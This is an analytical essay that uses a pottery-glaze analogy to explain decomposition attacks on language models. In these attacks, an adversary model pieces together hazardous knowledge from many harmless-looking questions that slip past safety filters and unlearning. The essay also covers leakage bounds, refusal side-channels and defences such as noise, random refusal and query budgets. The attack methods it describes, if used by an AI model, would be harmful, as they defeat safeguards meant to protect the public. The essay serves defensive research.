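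Even a careful list of forbidden answers may be incomplete. If two recipes produce the same blue and the pottery has listed only its own, a rival who learns the other can make the blue he wanted, yet the measured leakage is zero. For hazardous knowledge, compiling a fuller list would mean collecting the most dangerous answers in one place, and the list would still omit any that the compilers hadn't thought of.

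A rival's initial beliefs matter just as much. In the region where every glaze with more than 30 ingredients contains copper, a rival who doesn't know the tradition learns nothing about copper from hearing that a glaze has 34 ingredients. A rival who knows it and initially gave copper a 50% chance becomes certain, which is a leakage of one bit. If the provider's set of initial beliefs includes only the first rival's, the guarantee doesn't cover the second rival.

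Measuring the information is also hard in practice. *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), an earlier version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, cites "challenges with estimating mutual information" and instead has the attacking model search for replies with high relevance scores. Kaneko and Baldwin train a neural network to estimate the mutual information in three ways, each designed not to exceed the true value, and use the largest estimate.

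They call this estimate conservative, but it errs on the low side, which is dangerous for a defender. The minimum number of questions is a fixed amount of information divided by the leakage per reply, so underestimating the leakage makes the secret look safer than it is. If the expert's replies really leak 0.2 bits each and the pottery has measured 0.1, the minimum for the full recipe is 445 questions, not 890.

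## What experiments with language models have found

Glukhov and his co-authors tested their leakage measure on language models from 2024 in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A small model played the adversary, and a much larger model with safety filters played the expert. The small model answered a multiple-choice question alone, asked the larger model up to six harmless-looking questions, then answered the original question again. The researchers measured leakage as the change in the probability that the small model assigned to the right answer.

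The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Experts had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous. Glukhov and his co-authors kept only those that at least one of two automatic filters would have blocked, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. They also skipped any question on which the small model was already about 97% sure of one option.

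In one biology example, the small model initially gave a wrong answer a probability of 84% and the right answer 10%. After three exchanges, it gave the right answer 98.5%, a leakage of about 3.25 bits.

Most gains were much smaller. A 2024 preprint of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which covered only biology and chemistry and chose its questions by a slightly different rule, gives these averages, with standard errors:

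| Small model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flagged exchanges per question (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13, 0.58 |

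If an adversary always started at 25%, a leakage of 0.95 would take it to about 67% with base-2 logarithms or 81% with natural logarithms. A leakage of 0.38 would take it to about 45% or 52%, respectively. Real starting beliefs varied, and a few large gains like the one above can raise an average.

The jailbreak, an automated method called PAIR, was meant to make the larger model answer the forbidden question directly. It leaked less than half as much information as the harmless questions did in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, chemistry with Mistral, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). The results show that a filter can let through nearly every exchange while the adversary learns a good deal. They don't show that harmless questions work better than jailbreaks in general, because the experiment tested only one fairly simple jailbreak with few attempts.

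The method often failed. When a question asked for a single fact, the small model had no parts to ask about separately, so it repeated the question. In cybersecurity, it often left out context that the larger model needed. The small model also gained less, on average, from questions it had been more unsure about, even though it had more to learn from them.

### A model that had forgotten

One of the larger models had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 82% to 44% in biology and from 56% to 30% in cybersecurity, where guessing would get 25%. In chemistry, which the unlearning had not targeted, it fell from 64% to 54%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82% to 76%.

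Yet *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* reports that the harmless questions worked about as well against this model as against the others. Perhaps unlearning removed the answers to the test questions but left the ordinary facts that the small model could use to infer them.

But part of the gain may have come from the small model breaking the hard question into easier ones, which often helps language models as well as people. The experiment compared the small model's first answer with its answer after the exchanges, but it didn't include a run in which the small model answered its own easier questions. Its results therefore don't show how much of the gain required the larger model's help.

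The models are also two years old. Newer ones contain more knowledge and may have better filters, so the averages could be too low or too high for them.

### Do better models leak more?

A more capable model gives better answers to harmless questions, which might make those answers more useful to an adversary. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) supports this idea with a theorem and two experiments.

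Imagine everything that anyone has written about glazes. A rival asks five harmless questions, takes an answer to each from that body of writing, and combines them. Suppose he ends up with the secret recipe 30% of the time. This 30% is the composed risk of the writing. A model trained on the same writing imitates it imperfectly, so the rival's chance with the model's answers may be different. The theorem limits the difference:

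|composed risk of the model − composed risk of its training data| ≤ √(*k*Δ ÷ 2)

Here *k* is the number of questions, and Δ measures how badly the model imitates the training data on the questions it is allowed to answer. Developers score a language model by how low a probability it assigns to real text, and Δ is how much worse the model's score is than the best possible score. The unit of Δ is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

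The proof has four steps:

1. Δ equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers in the training data and the model's answers.
2. The adversary asks each question in a separate conversation, so the answers are independent and their divergences add up to *k*Δ.
3. Combining the answers into one result can't increase the divergence.
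4. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have divergence *D*, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(*D* ÷ 2). The event here is that the combined result is forbidden.

If Δ is 0.004 nats and the rival asks five questions, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. His chance with the model would then be between 20% and 40%.

Liao and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't imply that risk rises with size. A poor imitation could be riskier or safer than the training data, and improving it only has to bring it closer to that data.

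### Where the limit stops meaning anything

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Once *k*Δ reaches 2, the theorem's bound on the difference is 1 or more, so it guarantees nothing.

That happens quickly because Δ covers a whole answer, and a language model's shortfall accumulates with every token (a word or piece of a word). If the model loses only 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a Δ of 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing after two questions. With five answers of 60 tokens each, *k*Δ is 3 and the limit is 1.22. To bring the limit down to 10 percentage points for those five answers, the model would have to lose less than 0.00007 nats per token.

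Using the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead doesn't fix the problem. Its limit of √(1 − e^(−*k*Δ)) is always below 1, but it is still 0.97 when *k*Δ is 3.

Extra questions loosen this limit, whereas in Dinur and Nissim's attack they help the adversary. The two results don't conflict, because Liao and colleagues' theorem only compares the model with the training data. It doesn't predict the data's composed risk, which may itself rise as the adversary asks more questions.

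The theorem also fits chatbots less well than it fits a raw model that only continues text. Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests and to answer in a certain style, which deliberately moves them away from their original training data. If a chatbot usually refuses a question that is answered in that data, it gives those answers a low probability, and Δ becomes large.

### Instructions the model never saw

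Liao and colleagues' first experiment tested whether a model can piece together a text from scattered facts. They took 100 harmless how-to articles from WikiHow and had a language model break each one into separate facts. They mixed the facts into a collection of web text, left out the original instructions, and trained small models of five widths on the result. Then they measured the probability each model assigned to the missing instructions.

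Wider models assigned the text a higher probability. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since a better model assigns a higher probability to most ordinary English. Liao and colleagues therefore used a second set of 100 articles as a control, and report that the advantage over the control grew with model width.

The interpretation of this result depends on the control, which the paper describes in two different ways. According to the main text, the control instructions had their own supporting facts in the training data. If so, it is unclear why the models would favour one set, unless those articles happened to be easier. According to the appendix, one group of models trained on facts from the first set and another on facts from the second, and both were tested on instructions from the first. That comparison would show that the relevant facts help and that wider models make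 more use of them.

Even on the second reading, the models didn't write the instructions. At each token, the experimenters showed the model the correct text so far and measured the probability it gave to the correct next token. Someone who needs to see the first nine steps of a recipe to guess the tenth hasn't reconstructed the recipe. The models were also tiny, with three layers each, so the experiment supports a mechanism but doesn't estimate how large its effect would be in a commercial model.

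### Six hundred harmful aims

The second experiment used models that people can download or pay for. Liao and colleagues collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from exam cheating and insurance fraud to biological weapons. Only 100 of the aims fall under bioterrorism or chemistry. For each aim, a helper model wrote five neutral questions, one of eight models answered them, and the helper combined the answers. The helper stayed the same, so any difference in the results should come from the model that answered.

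Other language models compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would give more practical help. Within both model families that came in several sizes, these judges tended to choose the larger models' results.

In a separate test, the judges scored each result by itself from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. Another model sorted the 3,000 answers from each model into full refusals, partial refusals and ordinary answers:

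| Model that answered | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Mean score of the combined results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Gemma3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

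The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Across all eight models, nearly 90% of the answers contained no refusal.

The smallest model in each family refused least but its results scored lowest, so the larger models' advantage doesn't come from greater willingness to answer. Their answers presumably contained more that the helper could use. GPT-5.2 scored highest even though it gave the most partial refusals, which often still contained useful material.

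A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate, though. It may write longer or better organised answers, and nobody checked how many of the answers were true. The models also differ in their training and safety rules, which matters most when comparing model families. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright far more often than any other model, and Liao and colleagues suggest this is why it did badly in the paired comparisons. For example, it lost to Qwen3 8B more often than not, but scored slightly higher when the judges rated each result separately.

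### How far to trust the judges

The scores are suspiciously high. Qwen3 0.6B is small enough to run on a phone and has little knowledge of any technical subject, but results built from its answers averaged 0.845 out of 1. Each judge gave the maximum score in at least 68% of its ratings. The judges may be giving high scores to text that only looks like a competent plan.

The helper may also have contributed to the result. Liao and colleagues told it to use only the answers supplied, but a language model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training. They don't report what it would have produced with no answers, or with worthless ones. Without that baseline, a score of 0.98 doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 contributed. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with asking a model directly.

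The paired comparisons avoid some of these problems because both sides can draw on the helper's own knowledge. But a judge can prefer one of two useless plans, so winning a comparison doesn't show that a plan would work.

The judges also disagreed a good deal. There were four of them, and a model won a comparison only if at least three chose it. For Qwen3 32B against GPT-5.2, the judges split like this over the 600 aims:

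- All four agreed on 123.
- Three of the four agreed on 362.
- There was no winner on the other 115.

Although 81% of the aims had a winner, four judges tossing coins would produce one 62.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 for the pair Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2 and between 0.15 and 0.43 for the other pairs. Kappa can be low even when judges mostly agree, if one side nearly always wins, as happened when the smallest Qwen model faced much stronger ones. That doesn't explain the low kappa for Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2, because only 123 of the verdicts were unanimous.

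Liao and colleagues say that experts would have to review the results before anyone could use the scores as evidence of real-world harm. The ranking of models within each family is more believable than the scores, because two ways of judging produced broadly the same order. But both used language models to judge the same texts, and three of the four Gemma and Qwen models above 1 billion parameters scored within 0.011 of one another.

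*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft, September 2026) also found that harmless-looking consultations with a stronger model can improve a weaker model's performance on harmful tasks.

### When more messages did not mean more disclosure

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) suggests some caution about assuming that twice as many replies leak twice as much information. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios in which several language models, called agents, shared a task and some of them had access to protected information. The agents passed messages, used tools and read a shared memory, and nobody was attacking the system.

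Ogundoyin and Ikram varied how the agents were connected, in systems of two to ten agents. The overall disclosure rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. Disclosure to agents added as the system grew rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. The 0% is automatic, because a two-agent system has no added agents.

One explanation is that a detail is new only the first time it is disclosed. If the pottery's expert tells a colleague about the copper in her first message, later mentions can only spread that detail to more people. The upper limit on total leakage in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* grows with every reply, but actual leakage can stay below that limit and level off early.

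This evidence bears only indirectly on reconstruction, because the agents passed on protected details in their messages and nobody had to infer them from harmless answers. Leakage also varied 150-fold depending on the software used to connect the agents, so results from any one system may not apply to others. The pattern may not hold against a determined adversary either. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who repeatedly probed agents for personal details and found that more densely connected systems leaked more.

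### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help people do laboratory work, whereas the experiments above measured text or probabilities. In their randomised trial, published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

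The trial found no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole job. This is consistent with the earlier example of the potters, where a beginner with the complete recipe may still ruin the bowls.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect either, because so few people finished. The percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By a standard approximation, these results are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to models nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

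The trial's result for novices also doesn't apply to everyone. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of information is like the skilled potter who lacks only the recipe. The trial didn't test people like that, and it used models that are now more than a year old.

### Accuracy and number of questions together

Dinur and Nissim's theorem relates the size of the errors to the number of questions, but none of these experiments varied both. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* allowed at most six exchanges per question, and Liao and colleagues used five for every aim. The unlearned model and the different model sizes changed the quality of the answers, but nobody measured how far each answer was from the truth. The experiments therefore can't show whether an adversary stops making progress below some level of accuracy, however many questions he asks.

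Cohen and Nissim did measure this for a database, by simulating an attack on Diffix. They knew the secret bits and set the noise themselves, so they could see how the attack's accuracy depended on the noise and the number of queries.

A similar experiment with a language model wouldn't need any hazardous knowledge. Researchers could invent the glaze recipe, train a model on documents that describe it, and have the model answer questions about groups of ingredients without confirming any single one. They could make the answers less accurate in steps and let an adversary ask 10, 100 or 1,000 questions at each level of accuracy. Since they would know the true recipe, they could count the items the adversary got right without a judge. They should also count how many recipes the adversary recovered in full, since a nearly complete one may not work.

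Two comparisons would make the results much easier to interpret. In one, the adversary would get no answers, which would show how much it could guess from general knowledge of glazes. In the other, the model would give the same wrong answer every time and keep its related answers consistent with it. Extra questions might then help the adversary much less than they did against Diffix's independent noise.

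## Making answers vaguer or refusing some

The pottery's expert could stop a rival from reconstructing the recipe by adding errors to her counts, refusing some questions, or speaking only in general terms. But she can't tell the rival apart from the restorers and students she is there to help, so they would get worse answers too.

### How much noise a short secret needs

Dinur and Nissim's threshold is an error of about √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a share of *n*. For a database of a million records, that is an error of about 1,000, or 0.1%. For the glaze, with its list of 100 items, it is an error of about 10, or 10%.

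Most questions cover only part of the list, which makes the noise matter more. If a restorer asks how many of 30 metal oxides are in the glaze and the true answer is 12, an error of 10 could change it to 2 or 22. In the large database, the error for a question about a town of 50,000 people is only 2%.

Hazardous knowledge is probably more like the glaze than the large database. If a provider wants to hide only ten crucial items and discusses everything else freely, an error of √*n* is about 3, nearly a third of the scale. A chatbot might introduce an error that large by giving a very wide range or a badly rounded temperature.

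### Averaging the noise away

Suppose the expert adds a new random error to each reply, with a standard deviation of 10. The rival asks the same question 400 times and averages the replies. The errors mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √400, or 0.5. If he rounds the average to the nearest whole number, he gets the true count about 68% of the time, or about 95% of the time with 1,600 repetitions.

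The obvious remedy is to give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated. But when questions are asked in ordinary language, the expert has to recognise that "How many metal oxides are in it?" and "What's the number of oxides of metals?" are the same question. Otherwise each rewording gets a new error, and averaging the answers cancels the errors again.

Even if she recognises every rewording, fixed errors don't stop someone who asks different questions. Suppose the rival asks one question about each of 1,600 random groups. He then finds the 100 numbers that fit the replies with the smallest total squared error, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. He gets about 83% of the items right, or about 98% if he asks about 6,400 groups.

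The noise therefore has to grow with the number of questions. To keep this rival from getting more than about 69% of the items right over 10,000 questions, we would need errors with a standard deviation of about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh and fixed disguises in the reverse situation, where users want to hide something from the company that runs the model. Small firms ask chatbots about their prices and costs, and some software disguises the numbers before they leave the firm. Real costs are confidential, so Li and colleagues invented firms with realistic costs. Their attacker knew how the disguise worked, knew typical prices and margins in each sector, and could tell which questions came from the same firm. An estimate of a product's profit margin counted as a hit if it was within 5 percentage points of the true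 margin.

| Disguise, drawn afresh for each question | Hits after 1 question | Hits after 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (the weakest of three settings) | 18.9% | 51.1% |
| A secret scale that keeps numbers in order | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| A separate secret multiplier for each number | 17.8% | 33.9% |

An attacker who guessed from the sector alone would have hit 20% of the margins. Compared with that baseline, all three disguises seemed to work after one question. But even with the strictest noise setting, the hit rate rose by 8.3 percentage points over 16 questions.

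A second attacker, designed to compare fresh and reused disguises fairly, gained 30 points over 16 questions when the firm used a new secret scale for each question. When the firm kept the same scale throughout, the attacker gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker gets another view of the numbers only when the disguise changes, however often the firm asks.

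The experiment mainly tested repetition, because every question included the same product's price and cost. It also involved only 60 firms, and the margin of error on each hit rate is about 10 percentage points. Even so, the direction of the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of averaging.

A fourth disguise multiplied all of a firm's prices and costs by one secret number. A single question still revealed every margin, because the ratio of cost to price didn't change. Similarly, an expert who is vague about how much glaze she mixes but accurate about the proportions still reveals the recipe.

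### One wrong recipe for everybody

The pottery could get the benefit of a reused disguise by putting the errors into the recipe itself. Before answering anyone, the expert flips each of the 100 items with a probability of a quarter. She then answers every question from this altered copy. However many questions the rival asks, he can only reconstruct the copy, which is correct on about three-quarters of the items.

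She can correct her counts for the average effect of the flips, but the corrected counts are still typically off by about 5 for the 30 metal oxides and about 9 for the whole list. A restorer who asks about a single ingredient will get the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and asking again won't help her either.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to teach it consistent falsehoods about chemistry. Students would learn them, and some might rely on a false statement about which materials are safe to heat. A rival could still detect the falsehoods by checking a textbook, so this defence suits a trade secret much better than facts about the world.

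### Refusing at random

An expert who doesn't want to say anything false can stay silent some of the time. An early version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* describes a method called randomised response, adapted from a technique that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. For each question, the model's real answer goes out with probability *t*. Otherwise, the user gets an empty reply, or another reply that reveals nothing. The provider sets

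*t* = ε ÷ (the most that any one answer could leak),

or 1 if the result is more than 1. Here ε is the average leakage that the provider allows per reply. An empty reply leaks nothing, so the average leakage is *t* times that of the real answer, which is at most ε.

Suppose the provider allows a total leak of 1 bit over 1,000 questions, and the replies are otherwise independent. Each reply may then leak 0.001 bits. If the worst answer would leak 0.1 bits, *t* is 0.01, and the expert may answer one question in a hundred.

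The rule applies to harmless questions too, because the formula bases *t* on the worst question anyone could ask and the adversary who would gain most from it. If any possible answer could leak 2 bits, *t* falls to 0.0005, and a student who asks why glazes crack gets an answer once in 2,000 attempts. According to *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a model's usefulness falls to exactly *t* times its former level if empty replies are worthless to the user.

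The provider could instead set *t* separately for each question, which would let nearly all questions about cracks through. It would then need to estimate the leakage from every question reliably and choose *t* without looking at the true answer.

The limit also applies only to the average. Suppose the rival keeps asking which of the four metals colours the glaze. The answer would leak 2 bits, so the expert gives it with a probability of only 1 in 2,000 each time. Over 1,000 attempts, the rival has a 39% chance of hearing it at least once. The average leakage is about 0.8 bits, within the budget of 1 bit, but about two in five such rivals would learn the metal for certain.

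The answers that get through are accurate. A rival who needs 101 exact counts to reconstruct the recipe can still get them at *t* = 0.01 by leaving a program running overnight to ask around 10,100 times. A student with one question has to ask around 100 times and will probably give up.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Most providers refuse when a question or its answer looks dangerous, rather than at random. Dinur and Nissim warned that a database auditor's refusals can themselves reveal information.

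Suppose the expert again refuses any count that would expose an item. This time the rival asks how many of items 1 and 2 are in the glaze, then items 2 and 3, and so on up to items 99 and 100. An answer of 0 or 2 would expose both items in the pair, so she refuses. An answer of 1 doesn't show which of the two is in the glaze, so she gives it.

The rival now knows that the two items match whenever she refused and differ whenever she answered 1, the only number she ever gave. After 99 questions, only two recipes are possible, and each contains exactly the items that the other leaves out. If he knows that the glaze contains any one common ingredient, he can work out the whole recipe.

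A chatbot can make the same mistake if a filter checks its answers but not the questions. A rival names 100 additives and asks what each one does in the glaze. If the filter blocks only the answers about additives in the recipe, the rival can tell which of the 100 the recipe contains by seeing which answers are blocked.

Refusing some harmless questions as cover helps only a little. Suppose 40 of the 100 additives are in the glaze, and the filter blocks the answers for all 40 and for half of the other 60. A blocked answer raises the chance that an additive is in the glaze from 40% to 57%, and the 30 answers that get through rule out 30 additives completely. Refusals reveal nothing only if the filter blocks harmless answers as often as dangerous ones. In practice that means refusing by topic, so a student who asks about an additive the pottery has never used gets a refusal too.

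Partial refusals also reveal what the expert is withholding. If she says, "I can explain the base and the firing, but not the colourant," the rival knows to search for the colourant and has the rest of the recipe. With ten possible colourants, this reduces the number of possible recipes from 10³⁰ to 1,024. GPT-5.2's partial refusals may have helped Liao and colleagues' helper model in the same way.

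### General answers in place of detailed ones

In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completion, a training method meant to avoid the choice between answering fully and refusing. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers judge the model's answer instead of sorting questions into ones to answer and ones to refuse. The model should help as much as it can while leaving out details that would enable harm. For a dual-use question, that may mean a high-level answer with no working instructions.

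Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on 115 tasks. Each task had a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could serve either purpose. They added four rewordings of every dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers for helpfulness and harm, and unsafe answers scored zero for usefulness. On dual-use questions, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained in safe completion, scored highest for usefulness, with 0.63 out of 1 against an average of 0.48.

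High-level answers turned out to be a poor guarantee of safety:

| Type of answer to a dual-use question | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals were too rare to include. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that an abstract answer can still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points, and that models do better when they change the task. For example, if someone asks how to copy the pottery's glaze, the expert could explain how to design a different blue glaze.

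The table doesn't show that making a given answer vaguer leaves it just as dangerous, because the models chose how to answer and may have kept vague answers for the riskiest questions. A fair test would ask a model for both a general and a detailed answer to the same question. The grader is also imperfect. On dual-use questions, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human annotator. The human annotators were four computer science undergraduates, who might not recognise a dangerous hint about chemistry.

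The wording of a question also affected whether the answer was safe. When the researchers compared five wordings of each dual-use question, the answers were all safe for 53% of questions, all unsafe for 21%, and mixed for 25%. A rival who tried all five wordings would therefore have got at least one unsafe answer to nearly half of the questions.

Models were less consistently safe on requests for explanations and troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. This is worrying for hazardous knowledge because a rival can gain a lot from help with a failed attempt.

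### Whether coarse answers limit the leakage

Coarse answers limit the information in each reply. If the expert may reply only "few", "some" or "many", each reply can carry at most log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. But that is more than 1,000 times the 0.001 bits per reply that the provider allowed in the earlier budget.

The rival can also choose questions that get as much information as possible from a coarse answer, as he did when the expert rounded her counts to the nearest five. Even if she will say only whether a group contains more than 20 of the glaze's ingredients, he can find a group with exactly 20 and test other items by adding them one at a time. Each reply gives him a full bit of information if he thinks the item is equally likely to be an ingredient or not.

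An answer can also be informative without being detailed. Suppose the expert says, "In a kiln starved of oxygen, that blue would have come out red." The remark contains no quantities or instructions, but it points strongly to copper. She could give the weight of the bowl's clay to the nearest gram without revealing anything about the colour.

Safe completion doesn't provide a leakage bound like the one in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A grader decides whether each answer is acceptable, but nobody adds up what several acceptable answers reveal together. Uppaal and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results can't show how much a model trained this way would slow down someone who asks hundreds. The training may well make individual answers safer, but a provider can't use it to work out how many questions are safe to answer.

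### What a benign user can still learn

A provider that enforces a leakage limit also limits how useful its model can be. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* measures usefulness as the information a reply gives a benign user about her own question, and proves an upper bound on it.

Let *U* be the answer she wants, *F* the answer to a forbidden question, and *Y* the model's reply. Then

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ε + *H*(*U* | *F*) + *I*ₚ(*F*; *Y*).

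The left-hand side is how much she learns from the reply, in bits. On the right, ε is the leakage limit for one reply. *H*(*U* | *F*) is how uncertain she would still be about the answer to her own question if she already knew the forbidden answer. The last term is how much the reply reveals about *permitted* answers to the forbidden question, such as "cobalt" when only "copper" is forbidden. The bound holds for every forbidden question and every adversary on the provider's list, so the pair with the smallest right-hand side gives the tightest bound.

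The proof is short:

1. The reply can't tell her more about *U* alone than it tells her about *U* and *F* together.
2. What it tells her about both is what it says about *F*, plus what it adds about *U* for someone who knows *F*. The second part is at most *H*(*U* | *F*), because nobody can learn more than they don't know.
3. What it says about *F* divides into a forbidden part, which is at most ε, and a permitted part.

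Suppose a restorer's question is the same as the forbidden one. She needs to know whether the glaze contains copper before she can match it, she thinks the chances are even, and the pottery has forbidden both "yes" and "no". Knowing *F* would leave her nothing to learn, so *H*(*U* | *F*) is zero. No answer is permitted, so the last term is also zero, and she can learn at most ε. If ε is 0.1 bits, no method of answering can make her right more than 68% of the time. If ε is 0.001 bits, the limit is 52%.

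Suppose a restorer wants to know which of eight adhesives suits a cracked bowl. She considers them equally likely, so she needs 3 bits. The choice depends mostly on the clay, and knowing the colouring metal would reduce her uncertainty by only 0.05 bits, so *H*(*U* | *F*) is 2.95 bits. Under the bound, she can therefore learn nearly everything she wants, even if ε is 0.001.

The upper bound allows this, but it may not be achievable by any method. With random refusal at *t* = 0.01, she would learn 0.03 bits per question on average. The gap between 0.03 and 2.95 arises because random refusal treats every question like the worst one, so a provider that can tell the two restorers' questions apart could do far better for the second.

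Many benign questions fall between these two cases. Suppose the forbidden answer is the complete recipe, and a student asks whether the glaze contains any clay. The answer to her question is a tiny part of the recipe and would hardly help a rival. But anyone who knew the recipe would also know that answer, so *H*(*U* | *F*) is zero. She can learn more than ε only through the last term, when the reply makes some wrong recipes look more likely.

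That term disappears if the provider limits mutual information, which it must do for the leakage from separate replies to add up safely. The student then gets at most ε, like the restorer who asked about copper. This could affect a great many people in a dual-use domain, because someone who knew a complete hazardous procedure would also know the textbook techniques in it.

### Whether to accept the loss

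The argument for making answers vaguer or refusing some is that misuse can do far more harm than an unhelpful answer. A student who gets a vague answer can ask a teacher, and a restorer can have a chip of the glaze analysed, but nobody can undo an attack with a weapon. Uppaal and colleagues also found that when a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task safely, its usefulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. If models can usually offer a safer task that still meets the person's need, most benign users may lose very little.

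However, vague answers and refusals do the most harm to people whose work overlaps with the hazard. A doctor treating a poisoning may need the same facts a poisoner would want, and the patient could die if the answer is vague. Benign users also far outnumber attackers, and a determined attacker can repeat a question, reword it or ask about something closely related. The restriction could therefore harm the public while only delaying the people it was meant to stop.

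Adding noise to every answer is hard to defend when the secret is short. Errors large enough to stop a persistent attacker make the answers useless, while smaller errors can mislead people about safety even though the attacker can average them out. Refusing a short list of topics is easier to defend if a single successful attack could kill many people, as long as the refusals also cover harmless questions on those topics. For milder hazards, refusing a doctor's harmless questions would be hard to justify.

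## Limiting the questions, the askers or the model's knowledge

An expert can give accurate answers and still protect a secret if she answers few enough questions, answers only people she trusts, or doesn't know the secret herself. The answers she gives are still good, but the people who get no answers are worse off.

### Query budgets

A query budget is the number of questions that one adversary can get answered. Dinur and Nissim proved that errors well below √*n* do not protect the secret bits from an adversary who can ask enough questions. They also proved that smaller errors are enough if the adversary's time is limited. If he can take only *T* steps, errors of √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, protect each bit. Each question takes at least one step, so the time limit also restricts his query budget to at most *T*.

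Suppose a hospital has a million records and allows each user 10,000 questions. It adds a new random error, with a standard deviation of 100, to every count it returns. An adversary who wants one patient's diagnosis uses all 10,000 questions to ask about that patient. The average of his replies has a standard deviation of 100 ÷ √10,000, or 1, and the true value is either 0 or 1. He guesses right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If the hospital's errors were three times as large, he would be right 57% of the time.

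An added error of 100 is well below the sampling error for a million records, which is on the order of 1,000. With a budget, the hospital can therefore give researchers useful answers and still protect its patients quite well.

The result depends on what the adversary knows beforehand. Dinur and Nissim assume that each bit looks to him like an independent coin flip. They even let him see all the other records after he has finished asking, which doesn't help him because independent records contain no information about one another. Real records are often related. Suppose he knows that either all 100 people in a village caught a disease or none did. The true count is then 100 or 0, and after only 25 questions the average of the answers has a standard deviation of 20, so he would be right about the whole village more than 99% of the time.

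A budget also has to apply to each person, but most providers can only count questions per account. If the adversary opens 100 accounts that nobody connects, he can ask a million questions. His average for one patient then has a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes him practically certain of the diagnosis. To restore the original protection, the hospital would have to raise its errors to 1,000, the same as the sampling error.

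The attacker may not need the accounts if honest users publish the answers they receive, because he can read those without using up his own quota of questions. A limit that resets every month only slows him down.

### A budget for a short secret

The glaze has only 100 secret bits, so a budget well below *n* allows tens of questions. With 25 questions per person, the expert's errors would have to be about 5. A restorer who asked how many of 30 metal oxides are in the glaze might hear 7 or 17 when the truth is 12. She might also use up her 25 questions in an afternoon. Four friends who pooled their budgets would have 100 questions, so the errors would have to go back up to 10, or √*n*.

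The pottery could instead allow ten questions and answer them exactly. If all recipes are equally likely, each exact count gives at most about 4.4 bits of information, so ten answers give at most 44 of the 100 bits and can't reveal the whole recipe. But a rival can still learn any nine items he chooses by subtracting one answer from each of the others. If he already knows 90 of the 100 items, he can learn the other ten with his ten questions.

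Query budgets therefore work much better for large databases than for short recipes. If the dangerous part of a subject consists of a few dozen choices, a limit low enough to protect it would also stop most students from asking all the questions they need for their homework.

### Linking questions from separate conversations

A provider could let people ask freely and watch for questions whose combined answers would be harmful. But those questions may come in separate conversations and look unrelated. A rival might ask about suppliers of metal oxides one day, low-oxygen kilns another day, and photographs of the pottery's bowls later.

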